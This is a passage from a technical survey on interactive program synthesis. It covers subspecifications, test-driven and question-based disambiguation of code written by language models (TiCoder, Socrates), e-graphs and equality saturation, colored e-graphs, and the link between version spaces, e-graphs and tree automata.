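Students were often slowest near the end. One student, trying to match the months 01 to 12, had a pattern that accepted all of them except 12. He only needed to allow one more digit. The patterns were easy to edit locally, but the interface did not let students type in changes, and he ran out of time trying to get the search to add the digit. Three of the seven students who failed with the new interface were this close to a correct pattern. Seven of the 18 said they wished they could enter part of a program themselves.

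### Stating what one part must do

Anyone who wants to change a part of a program by hand needs to know what the rest requires of it. Nazari, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Program Synthesis by Localizing Specifications*, call this requirement a subspecification. Let *f* be a program that satisfies the specification φ, and let *h* be one part of it. A condition ψ is a subspecification for *h* if, for every possible replacement *g*,

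*g* satisfies ψ ⇔ *f* with *g* in place of *h* satisfies φ.

In the counter's program `x*2`, any expression *g* that replaces the `2` must satisfy 2 × *g*(2) = 4 after the first press, so *g*(2) must be 2. Both `2` and `x` meet this condition, so the user can see that the evidence does not yet determine this part of the program. If a press at 3 then gives 6, *g*(3) must also be 2, which rules out `x`. A subspecification like this one covers any expression, whereas a version space lists only the alternatives that the DSL allows.

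Subspecifications can also expose a mistake in the specification. In one example, the specification asks for a function that always returns either *x* − *y* or *y* − *x*, and gives the same result when its inputs *x* and *y* are swapped. A synthesiser produced a program for the absolute difference, which returns *x* − *y* if *x* ≥ *y* and *y* − *x* otherwise. The subspecification for the test *x* ≥ *y* requires only that it give opposite answers when two unequal inputs are swapped. The test *x* < *y* also meets this requirement, but makes the program return the negative of the absolute difference. This surprised one of the researchers, who had thought the specification described the absolute difference.

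Nazari and colleagues gave six tasks to 20 PhD students in computer science and engineering, of whom 18 provided complete data. Participants' answers were 90% more accurate and took 34% less time when they had subspecifications. The improvement was greatest on a sorting program from DreamCoder, a system that builds a library of functions without meaningful names. Participants with subspecifications were about 5.7 times as accurate on that program. The subspecifications showed, for example, that one function had to return 9 for the list 9, 2, 7, 1 and 7 for the list 2, 7, 1, which suggests that it finds the largest number.

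Participants had more trouble when the program was wrong. Suppose a result must never be negative, and a program returns *x* when *x* is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. No replacement for the first branch can fix the second, so the subspecification for the first branch is "false". Only two participants could explain what this meant. Participants who had subspecifications still did better on the debugging task that followed.

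### Correcting what a language model wrote

Users usually describe the program they want from a language model in English, which leaves even more unspecified than examples do. *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (2025) studied people who built software with ChatGPT. They ran 6,336 test cases and encountered 791 errors. Some errors occurred because the user left out information, such as the kind of data a function should return, and the model filled it in incorrectly. Others were the model's own mistakes, including some it introduced while debugging.

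A system can help people find errors by describing what the code does, but many true descriptions don't help. If a counter adds two at each press and the model has written `x*2`, the description "a press at 2 gives 4" is true of both the counter and the code. "A press at 0 gives 0" is true only of the code, so anyone who knows the counter can spot the error. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) ranked descriptions on this principle. In a study, 22 programmers found the ranking more helpful than the language model's own choices, but they only rated how helpful each description was.

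*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that rules out wrong programs using the user's answers about tests. TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. It runs every test on every program and shows the user a test that some candidates pass and others fail. Suppose someone wants a function that recognises two lowercase words with an underscore between them. The test might check whether the function accepts `aa_bb_cc`. If the user says it shouldn't, TiCoder discards the candidates that accept it.

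TiCoder ranks each test *t* by how evenly it splits the programs:

score(*t*) = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures).

For the counter, three of the eight programs pass the test "a press at 5 gives 10" and five fail it, for a score of 0.6. Four pass "a press at 0 gives 0" and four fail, for the maximum score of 1. So the best input to ask about depends on how the user can answer. If she can type the number, 5 is better because it separates all four predictions, but if she can only answer yes or no, 0 is better.

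In a study described in *Intent Formalization* (2026), 15 programmers judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it (p < 0.001) and reported less mental effort (p = 0.007). The tests they approved were also kept as checks on later versions of the code, which helps keep corrected errors from returning. In a larger simulation, where the known solution stood in for the user and every answer was therefore right, Fakhoury and colleagues found that five questions raised the share of correct first suggestions by about 46 percentage points.

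Real users make mistakes. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, tried to reduce them by asking about general behaviour. Their tool, Socrates, describes a kind of input and offers several possible results. For the counter it might ask, "If the counter shows more than 2, does a press set it to 4, add two, double it or square it?" Each remaining program must match exactly one option. Socrates looks for simple questions with options of similar size, so that any answer eliminates many programs. It measures this by

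1 − (programs behind the largest option) / (all remaining programs).

In this example, doubling is the largest option with three of the eight programs, so any answer eliminates at least 5/8 of them.

Barnaby and colleagues first tested Socrates and earlier methods with simulated users who always answered correctly. Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks, while the earlier methods found it in about 76% to 86%. Those methods checked whether the remaining programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, and most of their failures came from programs that agreed on those inputs but differed on others. FlashProg's questions about a single file have the same weakness.

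Eighteen computer science students then answered both kinds of question. They chose the right option in 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions but gave the right output for only 64.1% of the specific inputs. Accuracy improved most for photographs, where they had to identify people and objects themselves, and least for tables. Each answer discards programs, so a single wrong one can eliminate the intended program. If errors are independent, a user gets three multiple-choice questions in a row right 69% of the time, compared with 26% for specific inputs. Such a system therefore needs to let users withdraw answers. The simulated tests also guaranteed that the right program was among the candidates, whereas candidates generated by a language model may not include it.

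### Reading a program and watching it run

In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) asked twenty soccer players without a programming background to put on a mixed-reality headset, act out a tactic and explain it aloud. A model that handles images and text turned the recordings into a program. The players could inspect the program by reading it as a diagram of its decisions or by watching a simulated player carry it out and explain each step. They corrected it by speaking and by marking places on the diagram or the field.

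Most players had time for just one round of corrections. Afterwards, the diagrams contained an average of 16.7 percentage points more of the steps and connections that the players had drawn in their own sketches (p = 0.03). The players' scores for the simulated runs rose by 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The players were grading programs they had just tried to improve, which may have inflated the scores.

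Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure. Four of their programs got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and neither the diagram nor the simulation showed which condition it was. Another player ended her feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short. Corrections in ordinary speech are easy to give but can damage parts of the program that the speaker never meant to change.

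All 20 players found the simulated runs easy to follow, and 16 said the same of the diagram. Five reported that the diagrams became hard to read as they grew. But each run shows only the branches it takes, and Kim and colleagues point out that people would have to watch too many runs to see every branch.

Running a program also requires someone to choose its inputs. The PhD students who worked with subspecifications could run the code, but only one did, and that student could not make sense of the output. Others said it was hard to guess reasonable inputs for functions they didn't understand. *How Does my Circuit Work* (2025) extends subspecifications to circuits with memory and reports that people struggled to explain even fairly simple ones. Recording what such a circuit does is easy, but an engineer who wants to change it needs to know what it would do if one part were different.

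FlashProg, TiCoder and Socrates choose the case, so the user only has to judge it. This probably explains much of their success, and it makes judging what a program does the better starting point for most people. Users still need access to the program itself to make corrections that no output can express, such as removing a useless step, and corrections they already know how to make, such as adding 12 to a pattern that should match month numbers.

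## E-graphs: storing every expression known to be equal

An e-graph, short for equality graph, groups expressions known to be equal and keeps all of them. A person or a tool can use it to rewrite a program, for example to remove a useless step, without changing what the program computes. A learner can also switch from `x*2` to `x+x` without checking its examples again.

Researchers developed the ideas behind e-graphs in the late 1970s for automated theorem proving. *How to prove equations using diagrams* (2026) recounts that interest surged again after researchers combined e-graphs with equality saturation, a way of filling them by applying rewrite rules. Compilers now use the combination to find faster versions of a program.

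### Nodes, classes and merges

An e-graph consists of e-classes, which are groups of e-nodes that are all equal to one another. An e-node is an operator whose arguments are e-classes rather than particular expressions. Variables and constants are e-nodes without arguments.

In the counter's language, let X be the class that contains `x` and T the class that contains `2`. The program `x+x` is the e-node `X+X`, while `x*2` and `2*x` are `X*T` and `T*X`. All three belong to one class, D, because they double the number. The e-node `X*X`, which squares the number, belongs to a separate class, Q.

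Merging two e-classes records that their members are equal. The e-graph must then preserve congruence, the principle that equal parts make equal wholes. Singher and Itzhaky (2023), in *Colored E-Graph*, define it for any function *f*:

if *t*₁ = *s*₁, …, *t*ᵣ = *s*ᵣ, then *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ᵣ) = *f*(*s*₁, …, *s*ᵣ).

Suppose a learner stored `(x+x)+1` and `(x*2)+1` before it had found that `x+x` equals `x*2`. Once it merges the classes of `x+x` and `x*2`, the two longer expressions have the same operator and the same child classes. This makes them the same e-node, so their classes must merge too, which may lead to further merges among the larger expressions that contain them. The library *egg* (2020) made equality saturation much faster, partly by postponing these follow-up merges and doing them in batches, a step called rebuilding.

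E-nodes save a lot of space because they refer to classes. The e-node `D*D` represents nine expressions, including `(x+x)*(2*x)`, and an e-node that multiplies its class by itself represents 81. A class can also contain an e-node that refers to that same class. If the e-graph records that `x` equals `x*1`, then X contains an e-node whose first child is X, so X represents `x`, `x*1`, `(x*1)*1` and so on without end.

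### Equality saturation

A rewrite rule is a pair of patterns, such as `a+a → 2*a`, in which `a` stands for any expression. Ordinary rewriting replaces the left side with the right side, so the result can depend on the order in which the rules run. Equality saturation keeps both sides. Pal, Saiki and colleagues (2026), in *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, break the application of a rule into three steps:

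1. Find every expression in the e-graph that matches the left side.
2. Build the corresponding right side and add it if it is not already there.
3. Merge the classes of the two sides.

The program repeats these steps for all the rules until nothing new appears or it reaches a limit on time or size. Here is what happens to `x+x` with the rules `a+a → 2*a` and `a*b → b*a`:

| Round | New e-node | Class D afterwards |
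|---|---|---|
| Start | | `x+x` |
| 1 | `2*x`, from the doubling rule | `x+x`, `2*x` |
| 2 | `x*2`, from swapping the factors | `x+x`, `2*x`, `x*2` |
| 3 | none | unchanged |

The e-graph is now saturated. If the learner adds `x*x`, swapping the factors gives `x*x` again, so squaring stays in its own class.

*Sketch-Guided Equality Saturation* (Kœhler, Trinder and Steuwer, 2021) shows why it helps to keep both the original and the rewritten program. Its example program applies a function *g* to every number in a table, swaps the rows and columns, and then applies another function *f* to every number. It would be better to swap first and then apply both functions in one pass. One rule fuses two neighbouring passes, but here the swap separates them. Moving the swap doesn't make the program shorter, so a method that accepts only shortening steps never gets to fuse the passes. Equality saturation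 stores the rearranged program alongside the original and then fuses its passes, which reduces the program's size from 9 to 7.

After saturation, extraction uses a cost function to choose one expression from a class. If the cost is the number of symbols, an e-node's cost is 1 plus the sum of the lowest costs in its child classes. Extraction works upwards from the variables and constants and keeps the lowest-cost e-node in every class. This procedure works only if an expression's cost depends solely on its operator and the costs of its parts.

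Most e-graphs never reach saturation. A sum of ten different variables can be written in about 17.6 billion ways if rules allow its terms to be reordered and regrouped freely. A saturated e-graph represents them all with 1,023 classes and about 57,000 e-nodes, but each additional variable roughly triples the number of e-nodes. Such rules are useful in almost every language, and in practice they often exhaust the available memory.

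### Equal programs and programs that happen to agree

The nodes of a version space also stand for every combination of their children's members. But the programs in a version space agree on the examples seen so far and may disagree on the next one, while the members of an e-class agree on every input, provided the rules are true. A learner that finds `x+x` and `x*2` in the same e-class therefore does not need to look for a question that distinguishes them.

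One e-graph can hold all eight of the counter's programs. With a third rule, `a+b → b+a`, saturation sorts them into four classes:

- `2+2` and `2*2`
- `x+2` and `2+x`
- `x+x`, `x*2` and `2*x`
- `x*x`

These are the four behaviours still possible after the first press at 2. The e-graph does not record which of them fit the evidence, so the learner has to store that separately, but it needs to test only one program from each class. When a press at 3 gives 6, four tests are enough for all eight programs. If that reading was wrong, the learner changes its record of which classes fit. The classes do not change, because they do not depend on the reading.

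Classes also remove a bias caused by the vocabulary. Doubling had the largest starting weight only because the language has three ways to write it. A learner that gives equal weight to each class, instead of each program, starts each of the four behaviours at 1/4.

Two expressions in different classes may still be equal. Without the rule `a+a → 2*a`, `x+x` and `x*2` stay in different classes, and the learner counts these two forms of doubling separately. An e-graph contains only the equalities that its rules have proved so far, and a run that stops at a memory limit may miss many others.

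### Rules, costs and sketches

A user can steer equality saturation by choosing the rules, which determine the expressions the e-graph can reach, and the cost function, which determines the expression she gets back. If the cost function assigns 2 to multiplication and 1 to every other symbol, `x+x` totals 3 and `x*2` totals 4, so extraction returns `x+x`. Peleg and colleagues proved that no set of examples could express this preference. With an e-graph, the user can express it by setting one number, which she can change later without searching again.

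Neither method helps if the e-graph fills the memory before it contains the desired program. Kœhler and colleagues therefore let programmers describe intermediate stages with sketches, which are patterns that leave details open. A sketch can be one of four things:

- `?`, which matches any expression
- an operator with a sketch for each of its parts, such as `?+?`
- `contains(s)`, which matches any expression with a part that matches the sketch `s`
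- a choice between two sketches

In the doubling class, `?+?` selects `x+x`, and `contains(2)` selects `x*2` and `2*x`. The language has no sketch for "does not contain", but a user can discourage the use of an operator by giving it a high cost.

The programmer supplies a sequence of sketches. The system grows an e-graph until it contains a program that matches the first sketch, extracts the matching program that minimizes a cost function, and starts a fresh e-graph from that program to search for the next sketch. The e-graphs stay small because each covers only one stage of the rewriting. A badly chosen sketch can make the search fail, but any program the system finds is still correct because every step uses rules that preserve meaning.

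Kœhler and colleagues tested this on seven ways of optimising matrix multiplication. Without guides, equality saturation found two of the seven on a machine with 60 GB of memory. One of these, which divides the calculation into blocks, took over an hour and used 35 GB and 4 million e-nodes. With a single guide, it took 7 seconds and used 0.3 GB and 11,000 e-nodes on a less powerful computer. With up to three guides each, all seven searches succeeded in 7 seconds or less and used at most 0.5 GB. The guides contained 7 to 12 operators, compared with 90 to 124 symbols in the finished programs.

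The blocking search took about 25 times as long when the researchers used all their rules instead of only those that each stage needed. They also already knew what the optimised programs should look like, because earlier work had produced them with hand-written sequences of rewrites. The experiment therefore measured how much a good sketch saves, but not how easily a newcomer could write one.

Each new stage also discards the previous e-graph and keeps only one program from it. If a later sketch fails because the system extracted an unsuitable program earlier, the user has to change the earlier sketch or its cost function.

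### Finding the rules

Most people who use equality saturation still write their rules by hand. Pal and colleagues developed Enumo, a small language for discovering rules automatically. An Enumo program generates expressions, runs them on sample inputs and proposes a rule when two expressions give the same result on every input. A separate checker then tries to verify each proposed rule, and Enumo discards any that follow from rules it already has. Users choose which expressions to generate, so they can look for rules about addition before trying larger expressions that mix several operators.

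The researchers compared Enumo's rules with 725 that experts had written for the compiler of Halide, an image-processing language. They counted an expert rule as recovered if equality saturation with a tool's rules could prove its two sides equal. Rules from Ruler, an earlier tool that generates every expression up to a given depth, recovered 2.5%. Rules from a 141-line Enumo program recovered 90.9% when the e-graph started with both sides of the expert rule, and 84.0% when it started with only the left side and equality saturation had to derive the right.

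Sample inputs do not work for sines and cosines, because no general procedure can decide whether two such expressions are equal. For these, Enumo translates expressions into a form that trusted rules cover, runs equality saturation, and checks which of the original expressions have merged. It then extracts new rules with a cost function that penalises the operators used only for the translation. With these rules, a user does not have to go through the longer translated form every time.

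Pal and colleagues also asked three language models to propose rules for Halide. The checker found 36 of the 977 proposals to be false. After checking and a second round of prompting, the models' rules recovered 94.3% of the expert rules, slightly more than the 141-line program did. The models did worse than guided search for trigonometry, and in every domain each method found some rules that the other method's rules could not derive. The proposals need checking despite their low error rate, because one false rule can invalidate every equality in an e-graph.

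*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) uses rule discovery to check whether two implementations of a large AI model compute the same thing. It attaches values from runs to the e-classes and uses the current e-graph to narrow the search for missing rules.

### What one false rule does

Suppose a tool looks for rules by running the counter's programs at 0 and 2. Both `x*x` and `2*x` give 0 at 0 and 4 at 2, so the tool proposes the rule `x*x = 2*x`. The rule is false, but the tool adds it if nobody checks.

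The rule merges the squaring class Q into the doubling class D. If the e-graph also contains `x*x+1` and `2*x+1`, these now have the same operator and the same child classes, so congruence merges them. It then merges `(x*x+1)*3` with `(2*x+1)*3`, and every other pair of expressions that differ only in whether they use `x*x` or `2*x`. If the learner later adds an expression containing `x*x`, the e-graph treats it as equal to its doubling counterpart as soon as it is added.

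Now the counter shows 3, and the learner merges `x` with `3` to work out a prediction. By congruence, `x*x` equals `3*3`, which is 9, and `2*x` equals `2*3`, which is 6. Since `x*x` and `2*x` are in the same class, 9 and 6 end up in that class too. Subtracting 6 from both gives 3 = 0, dividing by 3 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying both sides by any expression shows that the expression equals 0. If the e-graph has rules for these operations, all its numerical expressions can end up in one class, and extraction may return any of them as the answer to any question.

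Deleting the rule prevents new merges but does not reverse the old ones. Moving `x*x` back to its own class is not enough, because the e-nodes for `x*x+1` and `2*x+1` have become one e-node, and a basic e-graph keeps no record that there were two. Other merges may have happened only because a true rule matched an expression that the false rule had created. The safe remedy is to saturate again from the original expressions without the false rule.

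Some systems keep enough information to do better. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, describe a solver for program verification whose e-graph stores a reason for every merge. To explain why two expressions are equal, the solver follows the recorded links from one to the other. Where a link comes from congruence, it explains the equality of the parts in the same way. For 9 and 6, the chain would be

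9 = 3\*3 = x\*x = 2\*x = 2\*3 = 6,

and a person reading it could see that the middle step is false. The chain is one proof, though, and removing the false step does not guarantee that 9 and 6 will separate, because another false rule may connect them by a different route.

Sundance also records merges in order and reverses them when its search backtracks. This makes it easy to undo the latest merge, but to withdraw an earlier one, the solver would have to undo every merge after it and then redo those that did not depend on it. Saved copies of a version space have the same limitation.

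An e-graph can help detect false equalities. In Sundance, if a class contains a constant, that constant always represents the class, so a single comparison reveals a contradiction when two classes with different constants, such as 9 and 6, are merged. But the false rule about squaring produces no contradiction until someone gives `x` a value other than 0 or 2. Herbie, a tool that makes numerical programs more accurate, deliberately uses some rules that fail for certain inputs because they lead to good programs. It has extra checks to find bad merges and recover from them.

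### Equalities that hold only under an assumption

The rule `x*x = 2*x` is true when `x` is 2, and the mistake was to store it as though it were always true. To reason about such a case, a learner could copy the whole e-graph and merge `x` with `2` in the copy. But most of the copy would be identical to the original, and a program with several conditions would need a copy for every combination, so four independent yes-or-no conditions would need 16 copies.

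Singher and Itzhaky avoid the duplication with colored e-graphs. An assumption can merge classes but never split them, because whatever is equal in general is still equal when `x` is 2. A colored e-graph therefore has one base layer for equalities that always hold and, for each assumption, a thin layer called a color that holds the extra merges.

For the counter, the base layer contains the four classes of programs. A color for `x = 2` merges X with T. By congruence, `x+x` then equals `x+2` and `2+2`, while `x*2` equals `x*x` and `2*2`. The doubling class already contains both `x+x` and `x*2`, so all eight programs end up together. Other assumptions give different groupings:

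| Assumption | Classes among the eight programs | Programs that merge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | |
| `x = 2` | 1 | all of them |
| `x = 0` | 3 | doubling and squaring |
| `x = 3` | 4 | none, since the results are 4, 5, 6 and 9 |

The number of classes is also the number of different answers a press could give, so a learner can use such a table to choose its next question.

Layers also make it possible to prove general facts by cases. For instance, the larger of two numbers *x* and *y* minus the smaller equals the distance between them, |*x* − *y*|. One color adds the assumption that *x* < *y*, and another adds the assumption that *x* ≥ *y*. The two expressions fall into the same class in both colors, and since one of the assumptions must be true, they are always equal.

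Singher and Itzhaky compared colored e-graphs with separate copies of the e-graph in a program that proves theorems by splitting them into cases. In the runs that both methods completed, colored e-graphs added about a tenth as many e-nodes per assumption as copies did. A simple version that put every e-node in the base layer saved about as many e-nodes but often ran out of time. An optimised version that stored some e-nodes only in the color that needed them took about as long as copying.

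The savings did not allow many more problems to finish. Across the six test suites, the copies ran out of memory 56 times and exceeded the one-hour limit 60 times, while the optimised colored e-graphs ran out of memory 5 times and exceeded the time limit 121 times. The tenfold figure refers to the number of e-nodes, and the saving in total memory may have been smaller because the implementation still copied one of the e-graph's internal tables in full for every color.

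Layers also suit a learner that has to revise its beliefs, because it can store a doubtful equality in a separate color and later discard that color without changing the base layer. This works only if the learner marks the equality as doubtful before merging anything. Singher and Itzhaky designed colors for exploring many cases at once and did not test them as a way to retract mistaken equalities.

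Some equalities hold only in one part of an expression. In `if x = 2 then x*x else 2*x`, the first branch runs only when `x` is 2, so `x*x` can become `2*x` there. Both branches are then the same, and the program reduces to `2*x`. A tool can prove this only if it can use `x = 2` inside the first branch without applying it elsewhere.

*Towards Relational Contextual Equality Saturation* (Hou, Laddad and Hellerstein, 2025) compares three ways to handle such contextual equalities. The first, used in a circuit design tool, adds e-nodes that carry the known conditions down into the branches. The tool reduced circuit area by 41% and delay by 33%, but the extra e-nodes made the e-graph much larger, and optimising one subtraction circuit took 22 minutes. The second copies the part of the e-graph inside each branch, which scales poorly when conditions are nested. The third is colored e-graphs, which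 Hou and colleagues consider promising and generalise in a mathematical model. Each context has its own set of equalities, and a context with more information always has at least as many. They present the model as work in progress, without experiments.

They also describe a problem that layers do not solve. Suppose a function adds 1 to its input `x` and is applied to 2. Within this call `x` equals 2, so the class for the function's body contains `x+1`, `2+1` and `3`. A tool should be able to replace the whole call with `3` but not with `x+1`, because `x` has no meaning outside the function. To do this, it would have to separate the expressions that mention `x` from those that don't, but e-graph systems have no operation for splitting a class. Kœhler and colleagues met a similar problem and decided not to split the class, because splitting would reduce sharing and conflict with congruence.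 Their system applies the rule only when no expression in the class mentions the variable, so it misses some valid rewrites.

### Rival formulas in one e-graph

The e-graphs described so far mostly contain different ways of writing one program. An e-graph can also store competing hypotheses, as long as the learner records which class belongs to each hypothesis. This is useful in symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. A common method, genetic programming, repeatedly alters and combines the best formulas found so far. Up to 60% of the formulas it tries are equal to ones it has already tried.

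*Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) introduces SymRegg, which keeps every formula it has tried in one e-graph. SymRegg alters or combines good formulas to make a candidate, then looks the candidate up in the e-graph before testing it. If the candidate is new, SymRegg fits its numerical constants to the data, stores its score, and runs one round of equality saturation to add some of its equivalent forms. Running only one round keeps the e-graph from growing too quickly, but it also means SymRegg misses some repeats.

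The researchers ran SymRegg 30 times on each of four real datasets, about the absorption of light, the flow of liquid through rough pipes (two versions) and the brightness of a supernova. Each run could test up to 50,000 formulas. Tiny-GP, a basic form of genetic programming, often needed ten times as many tests to reach the same accuracy. Operon, a highly optimised program, did better than SymRegg in some settings on one of the pipe datasets. It was also much faster, averaging 1 to 4 seconds per run, compared with 53 to 120 for SymRegg. So far, SymRegg's benefit is that it needs to test fewer formulas, which matters most when each test takes a long time. The researchers limited formulas to 12 symbols so that they could compare the results with a list of every possible formula.

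After a search, people usually see only the formulas that offer the best accuracy for their length. An expert may prefer a slightly less accurate one that makes physical sense. The command-line tool rEGGression (de França and Kronberger, 2025) lets her search every formula the algorithm tried. She can ask for the three most accurate formulas with fewer than five symbols, or for the best ones that contain or lack a given pattern. The pattern `v0 + v0`, for example, matches any expression added to itself. Because matching uses e-classes, it also finds `(x0+2) + (2+x0)`, whose two halves are equal but written differently.

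The researchers demonstrated the tool on measurements of a battery's capacity. The e-graph came from 100,000 tested formulas and took up 200 MB. They searched for a sine pattern and found it in only 30 expressions, which would be hard to find by scrolling through a list. The tool can also rank common patterns by the average accuracy of the formulas that contain them. This ranking does not use the equalities, so it counts `v0+(v1+v2)` and `(v0+v1)+v2` as different patterns, and a common pattern may appear several times in equivalent forms.

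The expert can also add her own formula. In the demonstration, the researchers noticed two simple terms that each fitted the data reasonably well, inserted their sum, and found that it fitted better than either. They could then save the e-graph with the new formula. If new measurements arrive, the equalities remain valid, but the scores and fitted constants need recalculating.

Queries matter because people can hardly read an e-graph directly. When Singher and Itzhaky drew the layers for their proof about |*x* − *y*|, they showed each color separately because the combined picture would have been incomprehensible. None of these papers reports a user study. Pal and colleagues describe their own experience of building rule sets with Enumo. De França and Kronberger demonstrate rEGGression on a single dataset, but they don't measure whether an expert using it chooses a better formula than one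 who sees only the usual short list.

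## Tree automata: the common form of version spaces and e-graphs

Version spaces and e-graphs both store alternatives for each part of a program and share those parts among many programs. Both are special cases of the finite tree automaton, an older device that accepts some expressions and rejects others. This connection lets researchers apply methods for one structure to the other. It also shows that neither structure can compactly require two parts of a program to be the same.

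### Accepting and rejecting expressions

A finite tree automaton gives a state to every part of an expression, starting with the variables and constants and working upwards. It has four components:

- a finite set of states, *Q*
- an alphabet, *F*, of variables, constants and operators
- a set of final states, *Q*<sub>f</sub>, chosen from *Q*
- a set of transitions, Δ, each of the form *f*(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ) → *q*

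A transition means that applying the operator *f* to expressions with states *q*₁ to *q*ₙ gives an expression with state *q*. The automaton accepts an expression if the whole expression can reach a final state.

Suppose a press takes the counter from 3 to 6. An automaton with three states, *q*₂, *q*₃ and *q*₆, can pick out the programs that fit. Only *q*₆ is final, and there are five transitions:

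- `x` → *q*₃
- `2` → *q*₂
- *q*₃ `+` *q*₃ → *q*₆
- *q*₃ `*` *q*₂ → *q*₆
- *q*₂ `*` *q*₃ → *q*₆

In `x*2`, the variable gets *q*₃, the constant gets *q*₂ and the product gets *q*₆, so the automaton accepts the program. It rejects `x*x` because it has no `*` transition from *q*₃ and *q*₃. It also rejects `x` on its own, because *q*₃ is not an accepting state. It accepts only `x+x`, `x*2` and `2*x`.

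*Program Synthesis using Abstraction Refinement* (Wang, Dillig and Singh, 2017) explains how to build such automata from examples. Each state stands for a value that part of a program produces on the example inputs. After the counter's first press, at 2, both `x` and `2` have the value 2, so they share a state, and two states are enough to accept all eight programs. For larger languages, Wang and colleagues limit program size because the automaton might otherwise need infinitely many states.

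*Synthesis of Data Completion Scripts using Finite Tree Automata* (2017), by the same three researchers, builds one automaton per example and intersects them, as is done with version spaces. With two examples, each state of the result is a pair, so after presses at 2 and 3, `x` has the state (2, 3) and `2` has the state (2, 2).

Real data can produce too many values to store. Wang and colleagues' system Blaze therefore uses states that stand for properties of values, such as "a matrix with four rows". The resulting automaton is smaller but may accept programs that don't fit the examples. When Blaze picks such a program, it finds finer properties that would have excluded it and builds a new automaton with them. On matrix tasks, Blaze was 90 times as fast as the version-space framework PROSE. *Presynthesis* (2026) builds on this approach.

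### The two translations

*Version Space Algebras are Acyclic Tree Automata* (Koppel, 2021) shows how to turn any version space algebra into a tree automaton. It first rewrites the algebra as alternating layers of unions and joins, treating a variable or constant as a join without children. Each union then becomes a state, and each join inside it becomes a transition into that state. The top union becomes the final state.

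After the reading of 6, the counter's version space has a leaf for `x`, a leaf for `2`, three joins and a union at the top. The two leaves and the union become the three states of the automaton above, and `x`, `2` and the three joins become its five transitions.

Koppel proves that the automaton accepts exactly the programs in the version space, and that the translation takes time proportional to the version space's size. The automaton has no cycles, because no part of a version space algebra contains itself. It may be nondeterministic, meaning one expression can reach several states. This happens when the same join belongs to more than one union.

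Joshua Pollock and Altan Haan connected e-graphs with tree automata in 2021. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (Suciu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an exact definition of e-graphs as tree automata, with e-classes as states and e-nodes as transitions. Every state must accept at least one expression. No expression may reach two states, a condition that restates congruence.

| | Version space algebra | E-graph |
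|---|---|---|
| State | union | e-class |
| Transition | join | e-node |
| Final state | the programs that fit the evidence | none |
| Can an expression reach two states? | yes | no |
| Are cycles possible? | no | yes |
| Two expressions with the same state | can fill the same place | are equal |

### The same programs with a different meaning

The equivalence covers the set of expressions that each structure represents, but not what it means for two expressions to be grouped together, as the last row of the table shows. In the two-state automaton for the counter's first press, `x` and `2` share a state. In a version space, this correctly means that either one can fill each gap, but in an e-graph it would mean that `x` always equals `2`, which is false.

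*Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023) also describes the states of an automaton built from examples as equivalence classes, but programs in the same class only have to agree on those examples.

Because of this difference, a simplification that is safe for a version space can make an e-graph incorrect. Suciu and colleagues give an abstract example, which can be illustrated with doubling and signs. Doubling a number never changes its sign, so sign(*a*), sign(double(*a*)), sign(double(double(*a*))) and so on are all equal. But if *a* is not 0, *a* and its doublings are all different numbers. A plain automaton can accept all these sign expressions with two states, one for *a* and all its doublings and another for their signs. As an e-graph, this automaton would equate *a* with double(*a*). A correct e-graph needs a separate class for every doubling, so it needs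 infinitely many. Pollock and Haan had described e-graphs as minimal automata, which have the fewest possible states, but this example shows that minimising can merge expressions that are not equal.

The two structures also suit different updates. To add an example, a learner intersects version spaces, which can multiply the number of states, while to add an equality, it merges states in an e-graph. According to Suciu and colleagues, the repairs that follow a merge never add states, though they can add expressions. *The Theoretical Aspect of Equality Saturation (Part I)* (2023), a blog post from the University of Washington's programming languages group UW PLSE, gives the running time of these repairs as about *n* log *n* for an e-graph of size *n*.

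Merging *q*₂ and *q*₃ in the counter's three-state automaton would be a mistake because it would discard the evidence from the press at 3. `x` and `2` could then each fill any gap, and the automaton would accept all eight programs again.

### Parts that must match

*Searching Entangled Program Spaces* (Koppel, Guo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a weakness that the plain forms share: they can't require two choices to match without storing each matching case separately. Its example starts with the nine expressions *f*(*t*₁) + *f*(*t*₂), where *t*₁ and *t*₂ can each be *a*, *b* or *c*. A version space algebra stores these in six nodes. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ must be the same, only three expressions remain, but the structure has to grow because a join always includes every combination. It needs a separate addition for each of *a*, *b* and *c*. If *f* took ten arguments with three options each, and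 both sides had to match in all ten, a plain automaton would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, separate additions.

An equality-constrained tree automaton (ECTA) keeps the compact structure for all nine expressions and adds a condition to the addition:

0.0 = 1.0

Each side of this equation is a path through the expression, with children numbered from zero. The path 0.0 leads to the first child of the addition's first child, and 1.0 leads to the first child of the addition's second child. The automaton accepts *f*(*b*) + *f*(*b*) and rejects *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). The subexpressions at the two paths must be written the same way, so `x+x` would not match `x*2`.

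Koppel and colleagues use these constraints to find programs whose types match. One of their examples, with names changed to be more descriptive, has a number `n`, a character `c` and three functions. `not` takes a truth value and returns one, `isEven` takes a number and returns a truth value, and `code` takes a character and returns a number. There are six ways to apply one of the functions to `n` or `c`, but only `isEven(n)` and `code(c)` satisfy the constraint that the argument's type must equal the type the function accepts.

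Before looking for programs, the system compares the options at both ends of each constraint and deletes any that have no match. This step, called static reduction, removes `not`, because no truth value is available as an argument. If the user asks for a program that returns a truth value, static reduction also removes `code`. No remaining function then accepts a character, so it removes `c` too, leaving only `isEven(n)`.

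When static reduction leaves several options, the system postpones the choice. It puts one shared placeholder in all the positions that must match and narrows the placeholder's options as it chooses other parts. Koppel and colleagues call this dynamic reduction.

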